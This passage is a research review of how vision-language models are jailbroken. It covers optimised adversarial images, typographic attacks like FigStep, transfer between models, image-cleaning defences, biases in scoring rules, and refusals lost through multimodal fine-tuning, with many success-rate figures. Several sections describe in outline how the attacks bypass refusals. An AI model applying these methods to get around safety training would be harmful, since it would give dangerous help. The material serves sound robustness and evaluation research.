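In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the text attacks of the time were good enough to measure robustness. They tried to make models produce particular toxic words in the middle of ordinary conversations. The better of two published text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna. Optimised images succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4, which keeps its language model frozen. They also succeeded every time on LLaVA, whose developers trained its language weights, and on LLaMA-Adapter, which changes the language model's computation.

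Carlini and colleagues then tested the text attacks on problems known to have solutions. Using GPT-2, an older and smaller model, they tried huge numbers of short texts until they found some that produced a rare word. They then had each attack look for a text with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of these problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that Vicuna is robust. They conjectured that stronger text attacks would defeat aligned language models as well.

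Bailey and colleagues soon tested a stronger text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Their main model was a LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, with language weights that had been trained rather than kept frozen. The text attack got past the model's refusals on 82% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 92% for the best optimised images and 4% for an ordinary picture of the Eiffel Tower. Optimised images whose pixels could take any values succeeded on only 64%. The researchers suspect that these images led the model to repeat an agreeable opening line without going on to answer.

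Images had a much larger advantage when the goal was to control the model's exact reply. Image attacks made this LLaVA answer any question with one fixed sentence 100% of the time, compared with 13.5% for text attacks. Images are therefore easier to optimise, but text can also get past refusals. In the FigStep researchers' tests on a frozen MiniGPT-4, disguising a request as fiction worked more often than an optimised image.

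Bailey and colleagues tested frozen models only on whether an image could make them output a fixed sentence. They optimised one image against LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. LLaVA produced the exact sentence 99.8% of the time, and InstructBLIP 80.6%. This shows that an image can control a frozen backbone's output very closely, although the experiment didn't involve refusals. Other researchers have forced chosen outputs from OpenFlamingo, where the image enters through cross-attention.

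### Producing toxic text and giving up refusals

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that the images in Qi and colleagues' study mostly make a model continue text that is already toxic. In training, the model is given the first part of an insulting sentence and the image is adjusted to make the next word more likely, when there is no refusal left to overcome.

They support this with a test in which they gave InstructBLIP, whose language backbone is frozen, and LLaVA-1.5, whose backbone isn't, an unoptimised picture and the opening of a sentence. The models continued about 20% of the most toxic openings harmfully, but almost none of the least toxic. By an automatic measure, 75.0% of the sentences Qi and colleagues trained on and 71.4% of the prompts in their continuation test were openly toxic, compared with 1.5% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set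 of harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that images optimised this way had much less effect on AdvBench and three similar sets.

That decline may be partly due to their measure, which counted toxic language in the answers and would give polite instructions for committing a crime a low score. Their objection also applies less to Qi and colleagues' test, in which 40 instructions asked for harmful help and people judged the answers. The continuation results, including the one for the frozen Llama 2, are weaker evidence about refusals.

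A later result strengthens the objection. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Qi and colleagues' method to Qwen2-VL-7B. On 315 plainly harmful questions from the FigStep set, the rate of harmful answers fell from 18.41% to 0.95%, even though they had optimised the image against that model. An image that makes insults more likely doesn't necessarily make a model more helpful to criminals. Methods that train on helpful answers to harmful requests target refusals more directly.

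An optimised image can also work like a written instruction. Bailey and colleagues wanted an image that would make LLaVA answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. They first tried to make the image's vectors resemble those of a sentence saying so, but couldn't get them close enough to have an effect. They then optimised the image to reproduce the answers LLaVA gave when it received the sentence. This worked on 85% of 20 test questions, including one about which river runs beside the tower. The image had nearly the same effect as the text, although its vectors did not resemble the text's.

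### Whether an image works on other models

Computing the gradient requires a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. An attacker would have to optimise an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

Qi and colleagues report that adversarial images transfer between all three of their models, each of which has a frozen backbone. Their summary gives results for only the most effective of four images for each pair of models. The appendix gives the rest, and the average effect is weaker.

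| Optimised on | Tested on | Toxic with a benign image | Best of four images | Average of four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 46.5% | 37.5% |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 34.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.1% |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 11.5% |

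Images transferred well between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use a Q-Former, the same type of image encoder and versions of the same language model. They hardly transferred to or from LLaVA, apart from one image in each pair.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with more than 40 models. Most came from the Prismatic family, whose training updates the language weights. The researchers optimised images to produce useful answers to harmful requests and used Claude 3 Opus to judge the results. Every image worked on the model it was optimised against, but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same encoder or language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once took no longer than optimising it against one. The resulting image defeated all eight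 but still failed on models outside the group.

Their explanation is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. So many different pictures can defeat a given model that the search quickly finds one, and it will probably exploit quirks of that model. The same freedom would therefore make images easy to optimise but hard to reuse against other models.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that images did transfer between very similar models. When two models started from identical parts and one received extra training data, an image optimised on the other raised the rate of harmful answers from the model with extra data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The rate was about 87.5% on the model used for optimisation. Transfer was nearly complete when the image was optimised against eight models closely related to the target. But images did not transfer between two models when only one model's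 connector had gone through a separate first stage of training. The researchers infer that the way image information enters the language model matters a great deal.

That would help explain the good transfer between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, since both have connectors based on BLIP-2's design. Frozen models could be more exposed than the Prismatic ones, because two developers who freeze the same chat model have identical language weights. No experiment here tests that directly. The closest is Bailey and colleagues' image for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which produced the fixed sentence 0% of the time on BLIP-2. But BLIP-2 had a different backbone, Flan-T5, and it is hard to make a model produce an exact sentence.

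Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute an earlier claim by Niu and colleagues that images optimised on frozen MiniGPT-4 models transfer to InstructBLIP, LLaVA and others. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and gave no baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues took the prompt from one of Niu and colleagues' published LLaVA examples and gave it to LLaVA without an image, they got nearly the same harmful answer.

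Cui and colleagues' method, UltraBreak, transfers better because it restricts the search. The image has to keep working when someone moves, rotates or resizes it, and the loss rewards answers with the intended meaning instead of one exact wording. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B. On AdvBench, that image raised the average attack success rate on five other open models from 5.96% to 52.19%. They don't describe any of these models as frozen, and none of them is BLIP-2, InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4.

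The method also rewords the request, which accounts for some of the rise. On LLaVA-1.6, the new wording succeeded on 91% of requests without the image, and the image added almost nothing. On three other models the image clearly mattered:

| Model | No attack | New wording only | New wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92% | 10.38% | 71.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.00% | 0.38% | 35.77% |
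| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.12% | 2.12% | 30.00% |

On three commercial models, the average rose from 20% to 32.26%. Judging by the percentages, each model probably received only about 50 requests, so the margin of error is around 10 points, and there was no separate test of the wording. The models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were also small and inexpensive, and are now well out of date. The results for open models are stronger evidence that transfer is possible between quite different systems, even though most attempts failed.

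### Cleaning the image

If an attack depends on precise pixel values, disturbing them should weaken it. Qi and colleagues tested this with DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then reconstructs a clean picture with an image generator. On MiniGPT-4, this lowered the rate of toxic continuations for the unrestricted image from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, depending on the amount of noise. The rate for the benign image was 34.8%, so cleaning removed the whole effect of the optimisation.

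Qi and colleagues conclude that all three noise levels worked, but their figures for the subtlest image, the one closest to the panda, are less encouraging. Cleaning reduced its rate from 53.6% to 37.5% at the middle level, but only to 48.1% and 49.8% at the other two. A defender wouldn't know in advance which level suits a particular image.

*UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5, whose language weights are not frozen. Without a defence, attack success was 81.61% for unrestricted images. DiffPure reduced it to 40.42%, simple blurring to 39.03%, and heavy compression to 37.70%. Randomly altering the text of the request only reduced it to 77.86%. These results suggest that the attack relied on fine detail in the image.

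Attackers can prepare for such defences. Bailey and colleagues, again using LLaVA, optimised some patches of altered pixels to work anywhere in an image. Visible shapes and letters emerged in these patches, and the attack still worked after considerable noise and compression. UltraBreak's images also contain shapes resembling text, so blurring might do little against them, though Cui and colleagues' experiments don't establish this. Qi and colleagues add that someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the cleaning step.

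### Failures that need no optimisation

This view accounts well for failures that appear only after a search, such as the rise from 40% to 82% on MiniGPT-4. It also explains why strong safety training and frozen weights offer limited protection. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks took about as long whether or not a model's language backbone had safety training.

The view can't explain why frozen models fail on pictures that nobody optimised. In the FigStep and HADES experiments, typographic images, ordinary photographs and even a blank image all made attacks on frozen versions of MiniGPT-4 succeed more often. An attacker can make such pictures without gradients or the model's weights.

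The explanations can still overlap, because one weakness that a search exploits may be that safety training never covered image vectors. Teaching a model to refuse harmful pictures might then make the search harder, though experience with image classifiers suggests that it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Cleaning images targets the optimised changes rather than the gap in training, so a printed request that remains legible after blurring can still get a harmful answer.

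## The view that the language model was weakly aligned from the start

Several of the early frozen models used backbones with little training to refuse harmful requests. When such a model answers a harmful request that comes with a picture, it may only be doing what its language model would have done without the picture, whereas the explanations so far assume that the backbone would have refused. Weak models also give many short, confused or irrelevant replies, which researchers have scored in different ways. On this view, many reported failures come from the backbone itself or from the scoring.

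### What the backbones had learned to refuse

Li and colleagues built BLIP-2 with two families of language models. They describe OPT as trained without supervision, meaning that it learned to continue text, and Flan-T5 as trained on instructions. According to Dai and colleagues, who used Flan-T5 again in InstructBLIP, those instructions came mainly from language benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice or classification tasks. Such tasks give a model little practice at declining requests.

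Li and colleagues warned that BLIP-2 inherits its language model's risks because the networks are frozen, including offensive language, social bias and leaks of private information. They suggested guiding the output with instructions, or training on data with the harmful content removed. Filtering only the captions wouldn't help much, since a frozen language model such as OPT keeps whatever it learned from text. Dai and colleagues advised against using InstructBLIP in any application without first assessing its safety and fairness in that application.

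Vicuna, the backbone of the first MiniGPT-4 and of some InstructBLIP models, is harder to classify. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), its developers fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. Most were with ChatGPT, which refuses many harmful requests, so Vicuna probably picked up some refusals by imitation. But Chen and colleagues, who repeated FigStep on MiniGPT-4, report that Vicuna had no dedicated safety training and that nobody had filtered its data rigorously. The Decoder reported that the developers used OpenAI's moderation service to catch inappropriate output in their public demo. That filter was separate from the model, so anyone who built on Vicuna's weights didn't get it.

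Llama-2-Chat, used in later versions of MiniGPT-4, is the only one of these backbones with extensive safety training. According to Chen and colleagues, this training included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards the answers people prefer) and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Given their harmful requests as text, the 7-billion-parameter version used a stock refusal phrase in about 84% of its answers, and Llama Guard classified only 0.07% as harmful. Vicuna-7B used a refusal phrase about half as often.

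Vicuna still avoided harmful answers to most blatant requests, but its refusals were very easy to overcome. In *How Many Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) sent 100 requests from a standard set to several text-only models and used GPT-3.5 to judge the answers. Version 0 of Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to two of the requests, and Llama-2-Chat-13B to none. When the researchers added a string of text optimised against each model, the figures rose to 95 and 23. Vicuna often did not refuse vaguer requests or requests for professional advice, even without such a string.

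### Which models can show a loss

An image can't remove a refusal that the model would never have given. That limits what each combination of model and backbone can show.

| Model and backbone | What the backbone learned from | What failures with images can show |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with OPT | Continuing text | Almost nothing about lost refusals |
| BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 | Instructions, mainly from language benchmarks | Little, unless a text-only test first finds refusals |
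| MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP with Vicuna | Shared chatbot conversations | A loss, on the requests that the model refuses as text |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat | Dedicated safety training | A loss, on most harmful requests |

Even the Vicuna row needs care, because later versions of Vicuna refuse more. Tu and colleagues list InstructBLIP's Vicuna as version 0, but Dai and colleagues don't give a version number.

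Lost refusals could explain slightly less than half, at most, of the rise in harmful answers that Chen and colleagues reported for MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B. FigStep raised the share of harmful answers by 26.3 percentage points, but only 12.9% of the model's answers to the same requests as text had contained a refusal phrase. Even if the image had turned every one of those refusals into a harmful answer, the rest of the rise would have to come from requests that the model, given text, had neither refused nor answered harmfully.

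The estimate depends on the phrase list catching every refusal, but the list probably misses some, such as a reply that only points out that something is illegal, so the true share could be higher than half. Still, a good part of this rise may well be useless replies that became useful, perhaps because FigStep's request to fill in a list is easier for a weak model to follow than the original question.

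### Refusing and failing to understand

BLIP-2 rarely did what users asked, even when the request was harmless. Zhu and colleagues tested it and MiniGPT-4 on 100 pictures, asking the models to explain memes and to write recipes, advertisements and poems, with 25 requests of each kind. Human evaluators judged that BLIP-2, with its largest Flan-T5 backbone, fulfilled 5 of the requests and that MiniGPT-4 fulfilled 65. BLIP-2's captions averaged 6.5 words, and its answers stayed short even after the researchers trained it on MiniGPT-4's longer descriptions.

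The recipe task is the most relevant to safety because, as in many harmful requests, the user shows a picture of something and asks how to make it. BLIP-2 succeeded on 4 of 25 dishes (16%) and MiniGPT-4 on 18 (72%). If neither model refused any requests, and dangerous objects were as easy to explain as dishes, their attack success rates would also be about 16% and 72%. BLIP-2 would then look far safer only because it was worse at the task.

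One way to correct for this is to divide a model's rate of harmful answers by its success rate on similar harmless tasks. Suppose a test found harmful answers to 12% of requests on BLIP-2 and 36% on MiniGPT-4. Dividing by the recipe rates gives 12/16 = 75% for BLIP-2 and 36/72 = 50% for MiniGPT-4. BLIP-2 would have answered a larger share of the harmful requests it was able to answer, despite its lower attack success rate. With only 25 recipes per model, a real correction would be rough, but an uncorrected comparison can rank two models in the wrong order.

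About a third of MiniGPT-4's image descriptions and poems were failures before its seven minutes of conversational training, compared with 1% to 2% afterwards. By reducing these failures, the training alone could have raised attack success without changing how often the model refused.

A model may also fail to recognise that something is harmful. Dai and colleagues asked BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP whether each of a set of internet memes was hateful. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen hateful meme as more hateful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 50%. BLIP-2 scored between 50.6% and 53.7% depending on the backbone, and InstructBLIP between 54.1% and 59.6%. The prompt included the words written on the meme, so poor reading doesn't explain the low scores. Models can refuse harmful content without being able to label it when asked, but scores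 this low suggest that they missed much of the harm in the pictures.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions of MiniGPT-4. Tu and colleagues asked models whether a named object was present in unusual photographs, and the right answer was always yes. MiniGPT-4 got 56% right with either size of Vicuna and 95% with Llama-2-Chat-7B. A model that always said yes would score 100%, so the Llama-2 version's score is little evidence that it understands pictures, but the Vicuna versions clearly had trouble with a very simple question. InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B scored 98%, and 91% when the researchers reworded the questions so that the right answer was always no. InstructBLIP therefore seems to understand pictures better than MiniGPT-4 does with a Vicuna backbone, which could explain part of any difference in their attack success rates.

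An old model can look safer than a much stronger one because it is less capable. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on LLaVA-1.5, whose language weights were trained, and GPT-4o. FigStep, which requires only basic reading, succeeded more often on LLaVA-1.5 (15.5%) than on GPT-4o (9.7%). But an attack that makes the model decode a disguised request succeeded on 56.6% of requests with GPT-4o and under 1% with LLaVA-1.5. Another, which surrounds the request with distracting pictures, succeeded on 23% with GPT-4o and none with LLaVA-1.5. The most likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5 couldn't understand the requests in the harder attacks.

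### How the scoring rule changes the result

Researchers have used at least three kinds of rule to decide whether an attack succeeded. The table shows how each kind usually classifies some typical replies.

| Reply | Rule: no refusal phrase | Rule: toxic language | Rule: harmful, on target and detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology and a refusal | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| A description of the picture | Success | Failure | Failure |
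| An insult that ignores the request | Success | Success | Failure |
| A vague but harmful suggestion | Success | Failure | Failure |
| An apology, then detailed harmful instructions | Failure | Failure | Success |

The first rule is the least reliable for weak models. By that rule, MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B failed on 87% of Chen and colleagues' requests when they were given as plain text, but Llama Guard classified under 10% of the same answers as harmful. The rule can also miss harmful answers, because its list of refusal phrases included "As an" and "I must", which can appear in almost any reply. With one hand-written text attack on Vicuna-7B, Llama Guard classified 64.8% of the answers as harmful, but only 55.0% contained no refusal phrase. At least 9.8% of the answers were therefore harmful according to Llama Guard but counted as refusals under the phrase rule.

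The two rules can give opposite results on whether an attack works. Chen and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 with three images optimised by Qi and colleagues' method. With one of these images, the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful rose from 9.7% to 34.1%, while the attack success rate measured by refusal phrases fell from 87.1% to 74.2%. A researcher using only the phrase list would have concluded that the image made the model safer.

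Rules based on toxic language have a different weakness, because they measure how readily a model produces offensive text and don't count refusals. Tu and colleagues asked models to extend sentences while showing them an adversarial image, and counted an answer as toxic if its score from the Perspective API passed a threshold such as 0.5. The targeted model (MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP or LLaVA) was 2.1 times as likely to give a toxic answer with an image optimised against it as with a clean image. Across all the models they tested, the increase was only about 5%. Oh and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, and counted an attack as successful if any of five Perspective scores passed 0.5. As with Qi and colleagues' continuation test, neither study can show how many refusals the images removed from MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP.

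BLIP-2 itself is missing from all four of these multi-model evaluations. Its reputation for being unsafe, or safe, rests on very little direct testing.

Jia and colleagues use the strictest rule for counting an attack as successful. They score each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 for both detail and how well it does what the user asked. The attack succeeds only if all three scores are at least 3. They ran five attacks on MiniGPT-4 with a Vicuna-13B backbone, all of which used the model's weights.

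| Attack | What it optimises | Success | Average harmfulness (of 10) | Average match to request (of 5) | Average detail (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPS | Image and text | 62.93% | 4.87 | 4.10 | 2.87 |
| Visual-adv (Qi and colleagues' method) | Image | 47.87% | 4.43 | 3.61 | 2.58 |
| UMK | Image and text | 37.07% | 4.19 | 3.26 | 2.36 |
| DeltaJP | Image | 24.47% | 3.84 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| ImgJP | Image | 15.40% | 3.76 | 2.83 | 1.93 |

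The highest success rate, 62.93%, came from an attack that changes both the text and the image. The best image-only attack succeeded a little under half the time. DeltaJP and ImgJP, which Niu and colleagues had scored by checking for refusal phrases, had the lowest success rates here.

Jia and colleagues blame the low success rates mainly on a lack of detail, which is consistent with average detail scores below 3 in every row. For ImgJP, the average score for matching the request is also below 3, so lack of detail doesn't fully explain its low success rate. Jia and colleagues suggest that answers may lack detail because the model remains somewhat cautious after it starts to answer, or because it can't write anything more specific. By design, their score doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. MiniGPT-4's recipes suggest that it can often give usable instructions, but nobody has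 scored those recipes for detail by the same rule.

### Which results survive

The increase in harmful answers on MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat is the most convincing result, because this backbone refused many harmful requests to begin with and the main tests measured harmful content in the answers rather than the absence of an apology. The FigStep researchers read the answers themselves, and the HADES researchers used a classifier.

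Changing the backbone is also a fairly direct test of the weak-alignment view. In the FigStep experiments, replacing Vicuna-13B with Llama-2-Chat-7B cut attack success from 83% to 24% with text, but only from 85% to 83% with images. If weak alignment were the main problem, the better-aligned backbone should have helped in both cases. The Llama-2 version may also have been more competent with images, which would have hidden some of the benefit of better alignment. But competence alone can't explain why a model that declined nearly every plainly harmful request as text answered most of them as images.

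The results for Vicuna hold up only in part. Images made MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B give more harmful answers, which matters to anyone deploying it, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from fewer refusals. With Vicuna-13B, there was hardly any increase.

Optimised images also remain a threat under the strict rule, because they can get a frozen model to give harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed help. But Jia and colleagues report no success rate for MiniGPT-4 without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the measured success rate was inherited from Vicuna. That share could be large, because the same kind of model gave harmful answers about 40% of the time with an ordinary picture in Qi and colleagues' test.

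Zou and colleagues scored ShiftDC's correction of MiniGPT-4 by refusal phrases. Refusals came back when they corrected the hidden states, but this doesn't show how many of the model's answers before the correction would have helped anyone do harm.

Future tests could remove much of this doubt by pairing every harmful request with a harmless one of the same form and presenting both as text and as images. If images raise success as much on the harmless requests as on the harmful ones, the model has probably just become better at following the task. If they raise success only on the harmful requests, they have probably removed refusals.

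## How much more is lost when the language weights are trained

In most current vision-language models, the language weights are also trained on multimodal data, so the models can also lose refusals through forgetting. Several studies have found that this training weakens refusals of plain text. It is much less clear whether the training also causes more failures when a request comes with an image, because hardly anyone has compared frozen and trained versions of the same model.

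### Forgetting after training on safe data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, turned Llama-2-Chat-7B into a vision-language model using the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. (They are a different group from the one that attached vision to GLM-5.2.) They first trained only the connector, a two-layer network, on captioned images, then trained the connector and all the language weights on questions and answers about images. Before any training, they removed examples that Llama Guard 3 or an image filter flagged as unsafe, so harmful training data is unlikely to explain the results.

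Llama Guard 3 also judged the answers. SorryBench and WildJailbreak are sets of harmful text requests, and many in WildJailbreak use tricks people have devised to get around refusals. SIUO combines text and images that are harmless separately but harmful together. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Test | Llama-2-Chat-7B | After training on images |
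|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, harmful answers | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Average for text | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, harmful answers | – | 96.4% |
| SIUO, harmful answers | – | 96.0% |
| FigStep, harmful answers | – | 97.6% |
| Average with images | – | 96.2% |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 68.0% | 19.6% |

The text average rose by 44 percentage points, whereas a frozen version would have stayed at 10.4%. The published averages give WildJailbreak almost 90% of the weight, but with equal weights the text average still rises from 8.7% to 42.2%, or about 33 points.

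The training did no general damage to the language model. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after.

When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna-7B, the model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its harmful answers to text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while its refusals of harmless questions hardly changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%. The XSTest result suggests that the earlier model became less inclined to refuse anything, but the Vicuna figures show that this can't be the whole explanation for the loss of safety.

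### Why the text and image figures can't be subtracted

On these text benchmarks, 44 points of the total loss can be attributed to forgetting, because both models received the same requests. The remaining 42 points, from 54.4% to 96.2%, can't be reliably attributed to images, because the image figure comes from different requests.

Lee and colleagues report no results for the image benchmarks' requests written out as text, either for the trained model or for the original Llama-2-Chat. Images would have added only 11 points if the trained model gave harmful answers to 85% of the text requests, but 66 points if it did so for 30%. The trained model's text result could well be high, since MM-SafetyBench includes the political and advice scenarios in which MiniGPT-4 failed over 90% of the time without a picture.

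The image scores are also too close to 100% to show moderate differences between models. Lee and colleagues' judge counted an average of 97.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers as harmful on the three image benchmarks. Yang and colleagues, using a different judge, measured 59.0% on FigStep and between 30% and 37% on MM-SafetyBench for a version of the same model trained with low-rank additions.

Lee and colleagues' experiments with safety training suggest that refusals of harmful text and refusals of harmful images are largely separate. When they added safety examples with images to the second stage of training, attack success fell from 96.2% to 3.1% on the image benchmarks, but only from 54.4% to 44.8% on text. They also gave a vision-language model built on Tulu 2 extra safety training that used only text. Attack success on text fell from 64.7% to 40.9%, while attack success with images fell only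 from 95.4% to 90.8%. Preserving a model's refusals of harmful text, as freezing does, may therefore do little to make it refuse harmful images.

The connector may matter more for image refusals. *SPA-VL* (2024) compares two ways of safety-training a LLaVA model, one that trains only the language weights and one that also trains the connector. The two versions did about equally well on harmful text, but the one with the trained connector was consistently safer on requests with images. The researchers suspect that training the connector helps the model detect harmful content in pictures.

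### How much LLaVA forgets

Other studies have found much less forgetting than Lee and colleagues did. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, which introduced the VLGuard safety dataset, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave vision-language models and their original backbones the same text without an image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind CogVLM, made a similar comparison with 400 harmful requests in *PolyJailbreak*. So did Li and colleagues in the HADES paper. All three studies compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose developers trained its language weights, with its backbone, Vicuna-7B version 1.5. The last row of the table is Lee and colleagues' own Vicuna version, trained by the same recipe.

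| Text requests | What counts as a failure | Vicuna-7B | After training on images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | Harmful answer | 28.9% | 26.1% | −2.8 |
| AdvBench (Zong and colleagues) | No refusal phrase | 3.3% | 6.5% | +3.2 |
| PolyJailbreak's 400 requests | Harmful answer | 36.5% | 45.0% | +8.5 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions (Zong and colleagues) | No refusal phrase | 9.5% | 26.5% | +17.0 |
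| SorryBench and WildJailbreak (Lee and colleagues) | Harmful answer | 11.6% | 58.7% | +47.1 |

The HADES change could be due to chance. The PolyJailbreak change is doubtful, because another table in that paper lists a rate of 37.0% for LLaVA, almost equal to Vicuna's, in what seems to be the same condition. LLaVA's text-only input in that study also contained a placeholder where the image would go, and the model gave it considerable attention.

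The kind of request probably explains much of the variation. Forgetting seems to leave refusals of blunt requests mostly intact but make them easier to overcome. When Zong and colleagues gave plain AdvBench requests to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, it failed to refuse 1.7 points more often than its backbone. When they added an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase, the gap grew to 24.4 points. Tu and colleagues found that LLaVA models gave harmful answers to plain requests 5.5 points more often than their backbones, and 17.3 points more often when the researchers optimised the attack against each model. WildJailbreak, which dominates Lee and colleagues' average, contains many disguised requests.

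MiniGPT-v2 is an exception. Its developers trained Llama-2-Chat-7B with low-rank additions, and the resulting model failed to refuse 19.0% of plain AdvBench requests, while the original Llama-2-Chat refused them all. With the added instruction, MiniGPT-v2 failed to refuse 22.5% and Llama-2-Chat 7.5%, a slightly smaller difference.

Zong and colleagues attribute the forgetting partly to harmful training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 of the roughly 665,000 examples in LLaVA's training set. When they removed these and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, its failure rate on unsafe XSTest questions fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. The improvement is 8 questions out of 200, so it could be chance. On the larger model, cleaning the data removed most of the XSTest loss but not the loss under the added instruction. Lee and colleagues' result also suggests that safe data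 is not enough to prevent forgetting.

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh et al., 2024) compares three models without frozen backbones, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2, with the language models they were built on. The researchers asked 40 harmful questions, both plainly and with four prompts designed to defeat refusals, and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. LLaVA gave harmful answers to the plain questions 6 percentage points more often than its backbone, Vicuna, and 27.5 points more often with the added prompts. The other two models showed smaller increases.

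Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that the models forgot how to respond to such prompts while learning to follow instructions about images. Their experiment can't separate forgetting from the effect of an image, because they used a blank white picture to stand in for text-only input. With the added prompts, the models gave more harmful answers when shown the blank picture than when shown a relevant photograph. For the plain questions, a 6-point difference is only about two questions out of 40.

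*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) describes a more direct test of the language weights. The researchers fine-tuned only the language model of a finished vision-language model, leaving the encoder and connector unchanged. The share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 0.38% to 45.38%. Changing the language weights can therefore be enough to remove many refusals, although these weights were changed after the model had already learned to use images.

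### Freezing some of the layers

Lee and colleagues also tried to find where in the backbone the forgetting happens. Earlier work on text-only models had identified layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-Chat as most involved in recognising and refusing harmful requests. Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to the model before and after its training on images, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of hidden states at each layer. The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers, fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and reached about 0.2 in the deepest layers.

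These measurements can't show which layers were damaged. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a change in an early layer also alters the hidden states in later ones. The measurements at the deepest layers may also just reflect the answer each model was about to give, as may FigStep's embedding plots.

Freezing selected layers is a better test. Lee and colleagues repeated the second stage of training with different groups of layers fixed:

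| Frozen layers | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Score on harmless image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2 |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only choice that helped preserve safety, and it did not lower the score on harmless tasks. Freezing the upper 17 layers did not help and made the model much worse at using images. The number of frozen layers therefore matters less than which ones are frozen.

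The first row is suspect because Lee and colleagues had reported 54.4% and 96.2% for full training of Llama-2-Chat, and the attack success rates in this row are almost identical to those for their Vicuna version. If 54.4% is the right baseline, freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered attack success on text by 13 points instead of 17. Either way, freezing prevented about a third of the loss in safety. On Vicuna, it lowered attack success on text from 58.7% to 47.6%, preventing about a quarter of the loss.

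Partial freezing has limited value because the frozen layers receive vectors from earlier layers that have changed, and pass their output to later layers that have also changed. The frozen layers keep their weights but no longer do the same computation, even on plain text. Freezing the whole backbone avoids this problem for plain text.

With images, freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered attack success by only 5 or 6 points. Lee and colleagues infer that the preserved safety knowledge is mostly about text. That is plausible, though a score near 100% would make any benefit look smaller than it is.

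### Frozen and trained models compared

The HADES experiments come closest to comparing a matched pair of models. Li and colleagues gave the same harmful text requests to MiniGPT-4, which has frozen language weights, and MiniGPT-v2, which has trained ones. Both models use Llama-2-Chat-7B as their backbone.

| Condition | MiniGPT-4 (frozen) | MiniGPT-v2 (trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone on its own | 0.13% | 0.13% |
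| Text only | 2.80% | 8.67% |
| Blank image | 8.80% | 34.00% |
| Related harmful photograph | 23.47% | 43.87% |

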